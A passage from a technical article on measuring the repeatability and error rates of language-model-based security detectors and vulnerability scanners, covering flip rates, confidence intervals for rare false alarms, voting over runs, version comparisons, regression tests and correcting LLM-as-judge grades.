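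Verdict flips that cancel out in the total matter only when people rely on individual verdicts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 26.1% of 31,132 public skills contained at least one vulnerability, and an estimate like this requires only a stable total. But when a hub has to decide about one particular skill, an opposite error on another skill doesn't help.

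Flip rates were highest on MalWild for all four detectors and mostly lower on synthetic skills, which were built from a limited set of attack patterns in each dataset. One would expect this pattern if ambiguous inputs have flagging probabilities near 0.5. A team that measures repeatability only on clear-cut examples will probably underestimate how often verdicts change in practice.

A detector's design may also affect how often its verdicts change. In skill-scanner, the language model can add findings but cannot remove those produced by the fixed rules, while in skillspector and AI-Infra-Guard a later model pass can discard findings. But the fixed rules cannot fully explain skill-scanner's lower flip rate, because on MalWild they block only 3 of the 95 malicious skills on their own. Yang and colleagues also cite documentation for skill-scanner that reports changed verdicts on 14% of skills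 over five runs at temperature zero. They measured flip rates only with Qwen3.6, so the detectors may be more or less stable with other models.

### Ten scans of the same library

A code scanner can return about the same number of findings on each run but flag different places in the code. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, measured this with BUGSTONE-E2E, a scanner from IBM Research. The scanner turns the public record of patched vulnerabilities into rules, lists every place in a program where a rule might apply, and removes obviously harmless places with fixed filters. A language model then classifies each remaining place as a bug or not.

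Wu and colleagues ran it ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, with gpt-5-mini as the model. The steps before the model are deterministic. In every run, these steps found 30,594 matches, filtered out 21,584, removed duplicates, and passed the same 8,115 candidates to the model in the same 1,345 batches. All the variation therefore came from the model's verdicts.

Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together the ten runs reported 243 distinct locations, of which 56 (23%) appeared in every run and 55 in only one. A typical run reported about 55% of the 243 locations.

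A published repeatability figure means little without its denominator. In the same experiment, 93.1% of the 8,115 candidates received the same verdict in all ten runs. This figure makes the model look much more consistent because most of the candidates were ones it dismissed every time. A developer sees only the findings, so the 23% describes the developer's experience much better.

The changes also came in clusters. Each batch contains candidates that match the same rule in the same source file, and the model judges them together. The 509 candidates that switched between "bug" and "false positive" fell into 153 of the 1,345 batches. Wu and colleagues measured the correlation between switches using φ, which is 1 if two yes-or-no outcomes always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.71 for candidates in the same batch and −0.001 for candidates in different batches. In effect, the model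 made one decision for much of a batch, so the 509 candidates represent far fewer than 509 independent decisions.

Findings supported by several judgements within one run had a 73.0% chance of appearing in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% for findings that rested on one judgement. A team can use the number of supporting judgements as a rough sign of stability without running another scan.

Extra runs added findings at a falling rate. On average, the second run added 32 new locations and the third added 18. Three runs covered 75.8% of the ten-run union and five covered 85.7%. To estimate how many locations the scanner would report if it ran indefinitely, Wu and colleagues used Chao2, a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area from repeated surveys:

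estimated total = observed total + [(m − 1) / m] × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

Here m is the number of runs, Q₁ is the number of findings seen in exactly one run, and Q₂ is the number seen in exactly two. Many one-off findings suggest that others have not appeared yet. With m = 10, Q₁ = 55 and 243 observed locations, the published estimate of about 302 total locations corresponds to a Q₂ of about 23. By that estimate, the ten runs found about 80% of the locations the scanner could report.

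The 302 locations are an estimate of the scanner's possible output, and some may not be vulnerable. Wu and colleagues didn't run the code to confirm the Pillow findings. They knew of 21 vulnerabilities in this version that the library's developers had later disclosed and fixed, but only five reached the language model. The filter removed two, and the scanner's earlier steps didn't list the other 14. Eight of those 14 were missed because the scanner had no rule for that type of weakness.

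A typical run reported one of the 21 known vulnerabilities, and all ten runs together reported four. Repetition raised recall from about 5% to 19%, but more runs could not have raised it above 24%, because 16 of the vulnerabilities never reached the model. The ten runs cost about $1,600. After the first few runs, the money might have been better spent on new rules.

On this library, switching between GPT-5.5 and gpt-5-mini changed the list of findings about as much as running the same model again. One GPT-5.5 run, which cost about $900, reported 127 findings. A single gpt-5-mini run covered 78% of them, and two gpt-5-mini runs overlapped by 79%. Other models differed much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reported only eight findings. The results may not carry over to other scanners, since ten runs of OpenAI's Codex security scanner on the same code overlapped less than BUGSTONE-E2E's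 runs did.

### Findings that match a reference scanner

Tal and colleagues asked whether findings recur more often when another tool also reports them. They used ten small JavaScript applications and took 44 findings from Snyk Code, a deterministic scanner, as the reference set. They ran five configurations of Claude models five times on each application, for 250 runs, and ran Snyk Code 50 times. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells Snyk Code, and they say that the scanner's perfect score means only that it reproduced its own findings.

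Of the 158 findings that matched the reference, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs, compared with 22 (14%) of the 161 that did not match. These totals combine the five configurations, so one bug can count up to five times.

| Configuration | Matched findings seen in all five runs | Unmatched findings seen in all five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Medium | 25 of 25 | 3 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 High | 25 of 26 | 3 of 6 |
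| Claude Opus 4.7 Max | 26 of 35 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 29 of 36 | 5 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 High | 29 of 36 | 5 of 54 |

The three Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 configurations produced 150 of the 161 unmatched findings, so the low overall recurrence rate mostly reflects those two models. The two Opus 4.6 configurations produced the other 11, and about half of those recurred in every run.

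Different matching rules also make the comparison between the columns less fair. A model gets credit for a reference finding if it reports the same type of vulnerability anywhere in the application. For unmatched findings, Tal and colleagues counted two reports as the same only if they had the same type, file and line. If a model moved a report by two lines between runs, a matched finding would still get full credit, but an unmatched one would count as two one-off findings. Some of the gap between 85% and 14% must come from this difference, but how much can't be determined from the published figures.

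### Is a recurring finding more likely to be true?

Repeated runs estimate r(x), the probability that the detector flags an input. That probability is evidence about the input only if true findings recur more often than false ones. Suppose 20% of a scanner's findings are true, and 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones appear in all five runs. Then one third of the findings that appear in all five runs are true, which is higher than the original 20% but still means most of them are false.

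In the Snyk benchmark, the models falsely reported SQL injection in all 25 runs on one application that had no database to attack. The application builds a database query by pasting in a user's input, which normally creates an SQL injection vulnerability because an attacker can type database commands in place of a name. Here, however, the function that receives the query is a mock that only prints the text and returns an empty list. More runs would not have exposed the error, because the same suspicious-looking code misled the models every time.

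In another application, the models again reported, in all 25 runs, an SQL injection that was not in the reference set. This time the code passes the query to a database, and Tal and colleagues think the vulnerability is probably real and that their own scanner missed it. Both reports appeared in every run and neither is in the reference set, so telling them apart requires reading or running the code.

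Real vulnerabilities can also appear in some runs and not others. In the Pillow experiment, the ten runs together found four known vulnerabilities, but a typical run found only one. At most one of the four can have appeared in every run, since otherwise every run would have found at least two. If Wu and colleagues had kept only the 56 findings that appeared in every run, they would have discarded at least three of the four. Four is a small sample, but this result is a good reason to use recurrence to decide which findings to check first rather than which to discard.

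None of these studies checked every finding and compared the share of true ones at each level of recurrence. That comparison would show how strongly recurrence indicates that a finding is true. The gap in the Snyk benchmark is some evidence that recurring findings are more often true, since a second tool also reported the matched ones. But that tool works from known patterns, and the models were also most reliable on familiar types of vulnerability, so both may be detecting the same well-known patterns.

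Consistent verdicts that code is safe can be equally misleading. Neef and colleagues tested a WordPress plugin with a vulnerability that lets an attacker plant a script in a comment. All six models missed it in all three runs of each of the five prompts, 90 runs in total, although the researchers confirmed that the published attack still worked. The plugin neutralises dangerous characters in the comment, then rewrites the result in a way that makes it dangerous again. Judging by their logs, the models that examined this code treated the first step as proof of safety. The attack also needs a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip the code. The misses make up a quarter of each model's results and count towards repeatability just as correct answers do.

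## How many test inputs and repeated runs does an error rate need?

With a budget of 5,000 detector runs, a team could test 5,000 inputs once each or 1,000 inputs five times each. Testing 5,000 inputs once usually measures the error rate more precisely, because repeating runs reduces only the error from random verdicts. Repetition is still useful when labelled inputs are scarce or when comparing two versions of a detector.

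### Error from the inputs and error from the runs

Suppose a team picks n legitimate emails at random from its normal traffic to measure a phishing detector's FPR. The detector flags email i with probability pᵢ, which is r(x) for that email. The team runs the detector k times on each email and calculates Fᵢ, the share of runs that flagged email i. The estimated FPR is the average of these shares.

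Fᵢ varies partly because some emails look more suspicious than others, and partly because runs on the same email disagree. A single run on email i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging k independent runs divides that by k. The law of total variance adds the two parts:

Var(Fᵢ) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / k

Averaging over n independently chosen emails divides the total by n:

variance of the estimated FPR = [Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / k] / n

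The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for tests of language models in general.

Take a sample of 1,000 legitimate emails. The detector never flags 900 of them, and it flags each of the other 100 with probability 0.2, so its FPR is 2%. If normal traffic has the same mix, then

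Var(pᵢ) = 0.1 × 0.2² − 0.02² = 0.0036

E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016

| Runs per email | Standard error of the FPR, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| unlimited | 0.19 |

Running the detector once on 5,000 different emails would give a standard error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for five runs on 1,000 emails. If the detector always flagged the same 2% of emails, the standard error for 1,000 emails would stay at 0.44 points however many times it ran.

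New emails need labels, though, and a label can cost much more than a run. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of runs per email is

k = √( [E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / Var(pᵢ)] × [cost of a labelled email / cost of a run] )

In the example, that is about 7 runs if a labelled email costs ten times as much as a run, and 2 if they cost the same. A team can estimate both variances from a pilot with at least two runs per email. The variance between runs may be large, given how often some of the skill scanners in the previous section changed their verdicts.

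A common mistake is to treat five runs on each of 1,000 emails as 5,000 independent results. This gives a standard error of 0.20 percentage points, when the correct figure is 0.26, or 0.44 for the detector with fixed verdicts. Averaging the five runs for each email and then calculating the standard error across the 1,000 averages avoids this mistake.

Testing at temperature zero also removes most of the variation between runs, but Miller advises against it unless the detector will run that way in use. If the detector in the example gives its verdict in a single token, at temperature zero it would answer "safe" for every email that it normally flags with probability 0.2. The measured FPR would be 0%, but the detector would flag 2% of benign emails in use. If such a detector samples its verdict, it's better to read the probability of "malicious" directly, which gives pᵢ without repeated runs.

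### This test set or all future inputs?

The formula treats the 1,000 emails as a sample from all the emails the detector might receive. If the team wanted to know the FPR on only those 1,000 emails, the first term would disappear, and the standard error would be 0.40 points with one run, 0.18 with five, and close to zero with thousands.

In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first quantity generalized accuracy and the second benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A security team nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because it has to deal with future emails.

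Keller and colleagues also tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. This method gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates variance between questions from variance between runs on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, describes two sets of questions on which the language models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the language models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic questions, their results varied more between runs on the same question, so repeated runs would be more useful to a tester there.

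### Intervals when errors are rare

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the detector flags 20 of 1,000 legitimate emails in one run, the interval is 1.1% to 2.9%. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Miller recommends it for tests with many questions.

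Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued in *Position* that many tests of language models are too small for confidence intervals based on the standard error. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width.

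For a detector's FPR, even thousands of inputs may be too few, because the expected number of errors matters more than the number of inputs. If the true FPR is 0.1%, about 37% of tests with 1,000 emails will contain no false alarms, and the usual interval for each of those tests will be 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual interval for tests with thousands of questions, but their main simulation spread the true accuracy evenly between 0 and 1, so it provides little evidence about rates this close to zero.

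The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the problem by using exact binomial probabilities. If the detector flags x of n emails, the 95% interval runs from L to U, where

P(x or more flags, if the true rate is L) = 2.5%

P(x or fewer flags, if the true rate is U) = 2.5%

For 20 flags in 1,000 emails, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 1.2% to 3.1%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the approximate Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. That preference is reasonable if the aim is an efficient estimate, but a team that has promised a customer a maximum FPR should probably accept the extra width, since for some true rates the other two intervals contain the true rate less than 95% of the time.

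With no false alarms, the calculation is simple. A detector with true rate U flags none of n independent emails with probability (1 − U)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided upper limit:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a test with no false alarms in 3,000 emails shows only that the FPR is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. (The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has a higher upper limit, 0.12%.) At the company in the first section, which receives 49,500 legitimate emails a day, an FPR of 0.1% would still mean about 50 false alarms a day. To support a limit of 0.01%, the team would need about 30,000 emails with no false alarms.

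The 3,000 emails must all be different. Five error-free runs on 600 emails also produce 3,000 verdicts, but if the detector gives each email the same verdict every time, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. The rule also assumes correct labels and a threshold the team set before seeing the test emails. Conformal methods can handle a threshold chosen from data.

Recall is often harder to measure because labelled attacks are scarce. If the phishing test in the first section contained only nine phishing emails, the exact interval for the models' 88.9% recall runs from 52% to 99.7%.

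### When test inputs come in groups

Emails from one newsletter template, or programs from one malware family, tend to get the same verdict. Survey statisticians measure the cost of such groups by the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of inputs per group and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on two inputs from the same group. Suppose the 1,000 emails in the example came from 100 templates, ten from each, and the detector had the same flagging probability for every email from a template. Then ρ would be 0.0036 / 0.0196, or 0.18, and the design effect would be 2.65. The standard error with one run would rise from 0.44 to 0.72 points, so the 1,000 emails would give about the same precision as 380 independent ones. Five runs would reduce the standard error only to 0.63 points, and no number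 of runs could reduce it below 0.60.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on mathematics problems generated from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.24 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Confidence intervals calculated without accounting for the templates were about equally wide in both cases, but in the second, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

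Grouping sometimes matters less. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where differences between repositories typically accounted for only about 3% of the variation in results. Taking 40 tasks from just two repositories still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 drawn at random.

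Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations for every pair of inputs in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a related method, which resamples whole repositories, on 40 programming tasks drawn from one repository. Its intervals never contained the true score because there was only one repository to resample. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests.

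A team can instead estimate ρ from an earlier test with many groups. Qiu found that results from ten earlier systems predicted the effect of grouping for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. For a new test, it is best to collect more campaigns or templates, with fewer examples of each. Inputs can also form groups because the detector judges them together, as it did with batches of code locations in the Pillow experiment.

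### Voting over several runs

A team can also build repeated runs into the detector and combine their verdicts. This changes the error rates themselves, so it has to test the combined detector. If each run flags an email with probability p, independently, then five runs produce

P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

P(at least three flags) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For the 100 emails with p = 0.2, these probabilities are 67.2% and 5.8%. Those emails make up a tenth of the sample, so the overall FPR is 6.7% if any flag is enough and 0.6% under majority vote.

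To see the effect on recall, suppose the detector always flags 80% of phishing emails and flags each of the other 20% with probability 0.4. For the last column below, suppose also that 1% of all emails are phishing.

| Rule | FPR | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 2.0% | 88.0% | 31% |
| Flag if any of five runs flags | 6.7% | 98.4% | 13% |
| Flag if at least three of five flag | 0.6% | 86.3% | 60% |
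| Flag only if all five flag | 0.003% | 80.2% | 99.6% |

Majority vote removes most false alarms here and loses less than two points of recall. It pushes each email's flagging probability away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1. If the detector flagged the difficult phishing emails with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, majority vote would raise recall from 92.0% to 93.7%. But it would also flag a legitimate email more often if that email's flagging probability were 0.6. No voting rule can correct a mistake that every run makes, as when Claude models reported an SQL injection in an application with no database.

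The table also assumes that the runs on each email are independent. They might not be if all five use the same search results or the same text from an earlier reasoning step. Suppose that half the time, this sharing makes all five runs give the same verdict, with the same flagging probability as before, and that otherwise they are independent. Majority vote would then have an FPR of 1.3%, halfway between 2.0% and 0.6%. If the runs always agreed, every rule would give 2.0%, the same as a single run.

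Correlation between runs also makes repeating them less useful for measurement. With the same half-shared runs, the standard error from five runs on 1,000 emails would be 0.36 points instead of 0.26. To make the runs more independent, the team should repeat the whole pipeline, including searches and tool calls, with a different seed each time.

### Comparing two versions

To find out whether a new version has fewer false alarms, the team should run both versions on the same emails. Suppose the old version flags 20 of 1,000 legitimate emails and the new one flags 12. From these totals alone, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.15). The verdicts on individual emails can tell the team more:

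| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both versions flag the email | 12 | 6 |
| Only the old version flags it | 8 | 14 |
| Only the new version flags it | 0 | 6 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.008 | 0.12 |

McNemar's test ignores the emails on which both versions agree. If the versions were equally likely to raise false alarms, each remaining email would be equally likely to favour either one. In case A, all eight favour the new version, which would rarely happen by chance. In case B, 14 favour the new version and six favour the old one, which is much weaker evidence even though each version's total number of false alarms is the same as in case A.

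Because the detector is random, two runs of the unchanged version in the main example would disagree on about 32 of the 1,000 emails. McNemar's test remains valid because these disagreements would go equally in both directions on average, but they can hide a real improvement. Repeated runs help more when comparing two versions than when estimating a single FPR, because both versions are tested on the same emails. If their flagging probabilities are identical, the differences between emails cancel. The standard error of the difference is then 0.57 percentage points with one run each and 0.25 with five, and it approaches zero as more runs are added.

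Miller gives a formula for the number of inputs that such a comparison needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B) / δ²

δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance across inputs of the difference between the two versions' flagging probabilities, σ² is a version's average variance between runs on the same input, and K is its number of runs per input. z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84 for a 5% chance of declaring a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

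Suppose an update makes the detector always flag 1% of legitimate emails that it never flagged before. Then δ is 0.01, ω² is 0.0099 and both values of σ² are 0.016. The team would need about 3,300 emails if it ran each version once on each email, or 1,300 if it ran each version five times. Five runs per email nearly double the total number of runs but require 2,000 fewer labelled emails.

Official guidance leaves such calculations to the tester. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to choose the numbers of items and trials by weighing statistical power against budget. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its guidance does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards. It builds on a NIST draft about automated benchmarks, which NIST opened for public comment in January 2026 and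 announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### A regression test for a random detector

Software teams run regression tests after every change to check that nothing has got worse. An ordinary test fails if a single output is wrong, which works badly when outputs are random. For example, if a detector catches each of 200 known phishing emails with probability 0.99, a suite that requires it to catch all 200 in one run will fail 87% of the time, even if the detector hasn't changed.

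Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, distinguish atomic oracles, which judge one run, from aggregated oracles, which combine several runs on the same input. They suggest that a strict rule, such as a required output format, should hold in every run, while a softer rule, such as politeness, needs to hold in only a majority of runs. They examined three popular open-source testing tools, Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard, and found that none could combine repeated runs of the same input in this way.

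The team should choose an error rate that it accepts and a higher one that it wants to catch, such as FPRs of 2% and 4%. If a detector fails when it flags more than 28 of 1,000 fresh emails, one with a true FPR of 2% will fail about 3% of the time, and one with a true FPR of 4% will pass about 3% of the time. A limit of 20 flags, or 2% of the emails, would be too strict, because the first detector would fail about 44% of the time.

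A sequential test usually needs fewer emails because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the team starts with a total of zero and tests one randomly chosen email at a time. Each verdict changes the total by the logarithm of how much likelier that verdict is at 4% than at 2%:

flagged: add ln(0.04 / 0.02) = 0.693

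not flagged: add ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.0206

For error chances of about 5% in each direction, the detector fails if the total reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and passes if it reaches −2.94. A detector that flags nothing passes after 143 emails, and each flag raises that number by about 34. On average, the test takes about 420 emails if the true FPR is 2% and 330 if it is 4%. A fixed-size test with the same error chances takes about 800.

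The team has to set these limits before it starts. If it recalculates an ordinary p-value after every email and stops at the first result below 0.05, it will reject good detectors far more than 5% of the time. It also needs a new email at each step, because repeated verdicts on one email estimate only the probability that the detector flags that email.

A 5% chance of a false failure is too high for a team that tests often. With 20 tests a week, a detector that meets the target would fail about once a week, and developers would soon ignore the result. Lowering the chance to 0.1% requires raising the failure limit from 2.94 to 6.86. Testing a good detector then takes only about 50 more emails on average, since it rarely gets near that limit. Rejecting a bad one takes about 800 emails instead of 330, which seems reasonable if it reduces false failures to one a year.

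Many teams instead rerun a failed test and accept the first pass. This reduces false failures but also hides real ones. If the detector catches a particular phishing email only half the time, a test that allows three attempts will pass 87.5% of the time.

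## How is a written finding judged right or wrong?

A tester can mark a verdict such as "block" by comparing it with a label. A written finding is harder to mark because it can have the right type and location but the wrong explanation, or the reverse, and two correct reports of the same bug may share few words. The tester therefore needs a rule for when a finding counts as a match for a known vulnerability, and the measured recall depends partly on that rule.

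### How the mark changes with the rule

Suppose a website lets customers download invoices. The function download() in the file invoices.py takes a year and a file name from the web request. It converts the year to a whole number, but it adds the file name to a folder path without checking the name. An attacker who asks for "../../passwords" can read files outside the invoice folder, a flaw known as path traversal. The reference list places the flaw on line 48, where the code opens the file.

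A detector reports path traversal on line 41 of the same function and explains that an attacker can put "../" in the year. The explanation is wrong because line 41 rejects anything that isn't a number.

| Marking rule | Mark | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same type anywhere in the application | match | both are path traversal |
| Same file and function | match | both are in download() |
| Same file and line | no match | line 41, not line 48 |
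| Same type, web address and parameter | no match | year, not file name |
| Same root cause | no match | the year is safe |

A developer given this report would look at the year, see that it was safe, and probably close the ticket. The root-cause rule is the most useful here, but applying it requires someone who understands the code. The rules that need less expertise can also be too strict. If the detector had correctly traced the flaw to the file name but called it "improper input validation", it would have found the bug but failed any rule that requires the flaw type to match.

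Rules that judge a finding by its location usually take the correct location from the fix. As Wu and colleagues point out, a patch may add its check some distance from the dangerous operation, so a finding that names the operation itself can fail to match. A rule that accepts only findings on changed lines can also reject a correct finding. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that a code change can switch on a feature and so expose a flaw in unchanged code.

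Recall figures from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different rules for counting a finding as correct. The Snyk benchmark credited a model for naming the right vulnerability type anywhere in the application. Neef and colleagues required the type, web address and parameter to match the published exploit. Two of them searched 360 reports for keywords such as file names, then read the passages they found, and disagreed in fewer than five cases. Searching by keyword saved much reading but could miss a correct finding that was worded unusually.

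### A longer reference list for wolfSSL

The reference list of known vulnerabilities matters as much as the rule for judging findings against it. Wu and colleagues compared their scanner, BUGSTONE-E2E, with three others on an old version of wolfSSL, a heavily audited encryption library. Their list started with nine vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed. On a list that short, a scanner that finds 55% of vulnerabilities would find, on average, only about 1.4 more than one that finds 40%.

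They then built a longer list from the release notes of the next three versions, which name 68 vulnerabilities. For each one, they searched the old version for the code that the fix had replaced. They located 64, including the original nine. They counted a finding as a hit if it named the same file and function as the fix.

An automatic matcher applied this rule. The researchers checked the matcher against their own marks for the nine original vulnerabilities across seven scanner configurations, and the two agreed on 59 of 63 decisions (94%). The exact 95% interval is about 85% to 98% if the decisions are independent, but wider in practice because the same nine vulnerabilities were used in every configuration. In two of the four disagreements, the matcher credited a competing scanner with a vulnerability that the scanner had not identified.

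| Scanner | Model | Found, out of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BUGSTONE-E2E | gpt-5-mini | 33 (52%) |
| OpenAI's Codex security scanner | GPT-5.5 | 22 (34%) |
| Anthropic's reference scanner | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 (23%) |
| Visa's scanner | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 (5%) |

Anthropic's and Visa's scanners found none of the original nine vulnerabilities, but on the longer list of 64, Anthropic's found 15 and Visa's found three. If nine vulnerabilities were drawn at random from the 64, a scanner that finds three of the 64 would miss all nine 63% of the time, so Visa's zero was unremarkable. A scanner that finds 15 would miss all nine only 7% of the time, so Anthropic's was either unlucky or faced nine unusually hard cases. The longer list corrected a misleading result for a competitor, which is a good reason to trust the researchers' intentions.

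The ranking is less certain because it comes from one library and the scanners used different models. BUGSTONE-E2E's rules also come from vulnerabilities published between 2022 and 2026, so some of the 64 vulnerabilities may have contributed to the rules that found them.

### Findings that match nothing

One BUGSTONE-E2E configuration reported 103 findings on wolfSSL. BUGSTONE-E2E's two configurations together matched only 35 of the 64 known vulnerabilities on the reference list, so roughly two thirds of the 103 findings matched none of them. Precision could be anywhere from about one third, if all the unmatched findings are false, to 100%, if they are all real. The reference list can't narrow this range because it contains only vulnerabilities that the developers had disclosed by June 2026.

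Neef and colleagues also could not check all of their 1,600-plus findings in WordPress plugins, so they reported how often each model found the known vulnerability and made no claim about false positives.

Checking a random sample of the unmatched findings by hand narrows the range with less work. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a scanner flagged 22,568 places in the Linux kernel, and reviewers confirmed 246 of the 400 they examined. If those 400 were a random sample, between 57% and 66% of all the flagged places would be real vulnerabilities, with 95% confidence. Until someone does this check, a test report should list unmatched findings as unresolved.

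### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A detector can also correctly label code as vulnerable but give a reason unrelated to the flaw. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this called SecLLMHolmes. It has 228 pieces of code, some vulnerable and some patched, each with a reference explanation of about 100 words. Three experts wrote 48 of the explanations and agreed closely on them, and one of the three then wrote the rest.

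In one example, a C function replaces special characters in a user's text. It reserves four bytes for each input character, but an ampersand expands to five, so text full of ampersands overflows the buffer. One of Google's PaLM 2 models correctly labeled the function vulnerable, but its explanation included the false claim that the function never checks the input's length, which it does a few lines earlier. In another example, a PaLM 2 model correctly described a filter that blocked semicolons but let through other characters that can start a command, yet labeled the code safe.

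Ullah and colleagues found that answers and reasons agreed in the vast majority of cases, but every model sometimes gave a correct reason and then a wrong answer. The published rate of correct reasoning counts only correct answers that came with a reason, so it can be much higher than the share of all questions where a model got both right. With one prompt, a PaLM 2 model answered 24 of 48 questions correctly and gave reasons for 15 of those, of which 14 were right. Its rate was 14/15, or 93%, but it gave both a right answer and a right reason for only 14 of the 48 questions, or 29%.

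Testing a detector on patched copies of vulnerable code is a way to check its findings without reading its explanations. On the ampersand example, another PaLM 2 model labeled both the vulnerable and patched versions vulnerable in all ten runs on each. Its answers on the vulnerable version were correct, but they evidently didn't depend on the flaw.

These models are from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The 2026 scanner studies graded findings mainly by type and location, so they offer only indirect evidence about explanations. On wolfSSL, the two findings wrongly credited as correct gave the right function but did not identify the bug. In the WordPress plugin whose flaw every model missed, some models examined the right code and argued that it was safe. Wrong reasoning about the right code still happens, but neither study measured how often.

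### Marking by another model

Reading explanations is slow, so testers often use a language model to grade them. Ullah and colleagues combined two measures of text similarity with a judgement from GPT-4, and accepted an explanation if it passed at least two of the three checks. GPT-4 alone graded 48 of 50 examples correctly, though it was also one of the models under test.

A judge like this can accept wrong findings and reject right ones. Its sensitivity is the share of right findings that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong findings that it rejects. Then

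observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

where the observed rate is the share of findings that the judge accepts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 accepts 30% of 1,000 findings. The corrected rate is 0.1/0.7, or 14%, so about 143 findings are right. The judge accepts 129 of them, along with 171 of the 857 wrong ones. Most of the findings it accepts are therefore wrong, and the correction doesn't identify which ones. The formula also needs both error rates separately, so the wolfSSL matcher's 94% agreement is not enough to correct its results.

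A team has to estimate the two rates from findings that people have marked, and these estimates have errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include them in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n findings, θ is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity and b is the specificity. The team has marked m₁ findings as right and m₀ as wrong by hand. With 100 of each, the 95% interval in the example is about 4% to 25%. A small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend changes it to about 2% to 24%. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the interval would be 10% to 18%.

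Most of the extra width comes from the specificity, because most of the findings are wrong. Hand-marking 180 wrong findings and 20 right ones, instead of 100 of each, would reduce the margin of error from 10.5 to 8.7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten of each to find a good split.

The correction works badly with a poor judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and notes that reusing one set of hand-marked examples for several models assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

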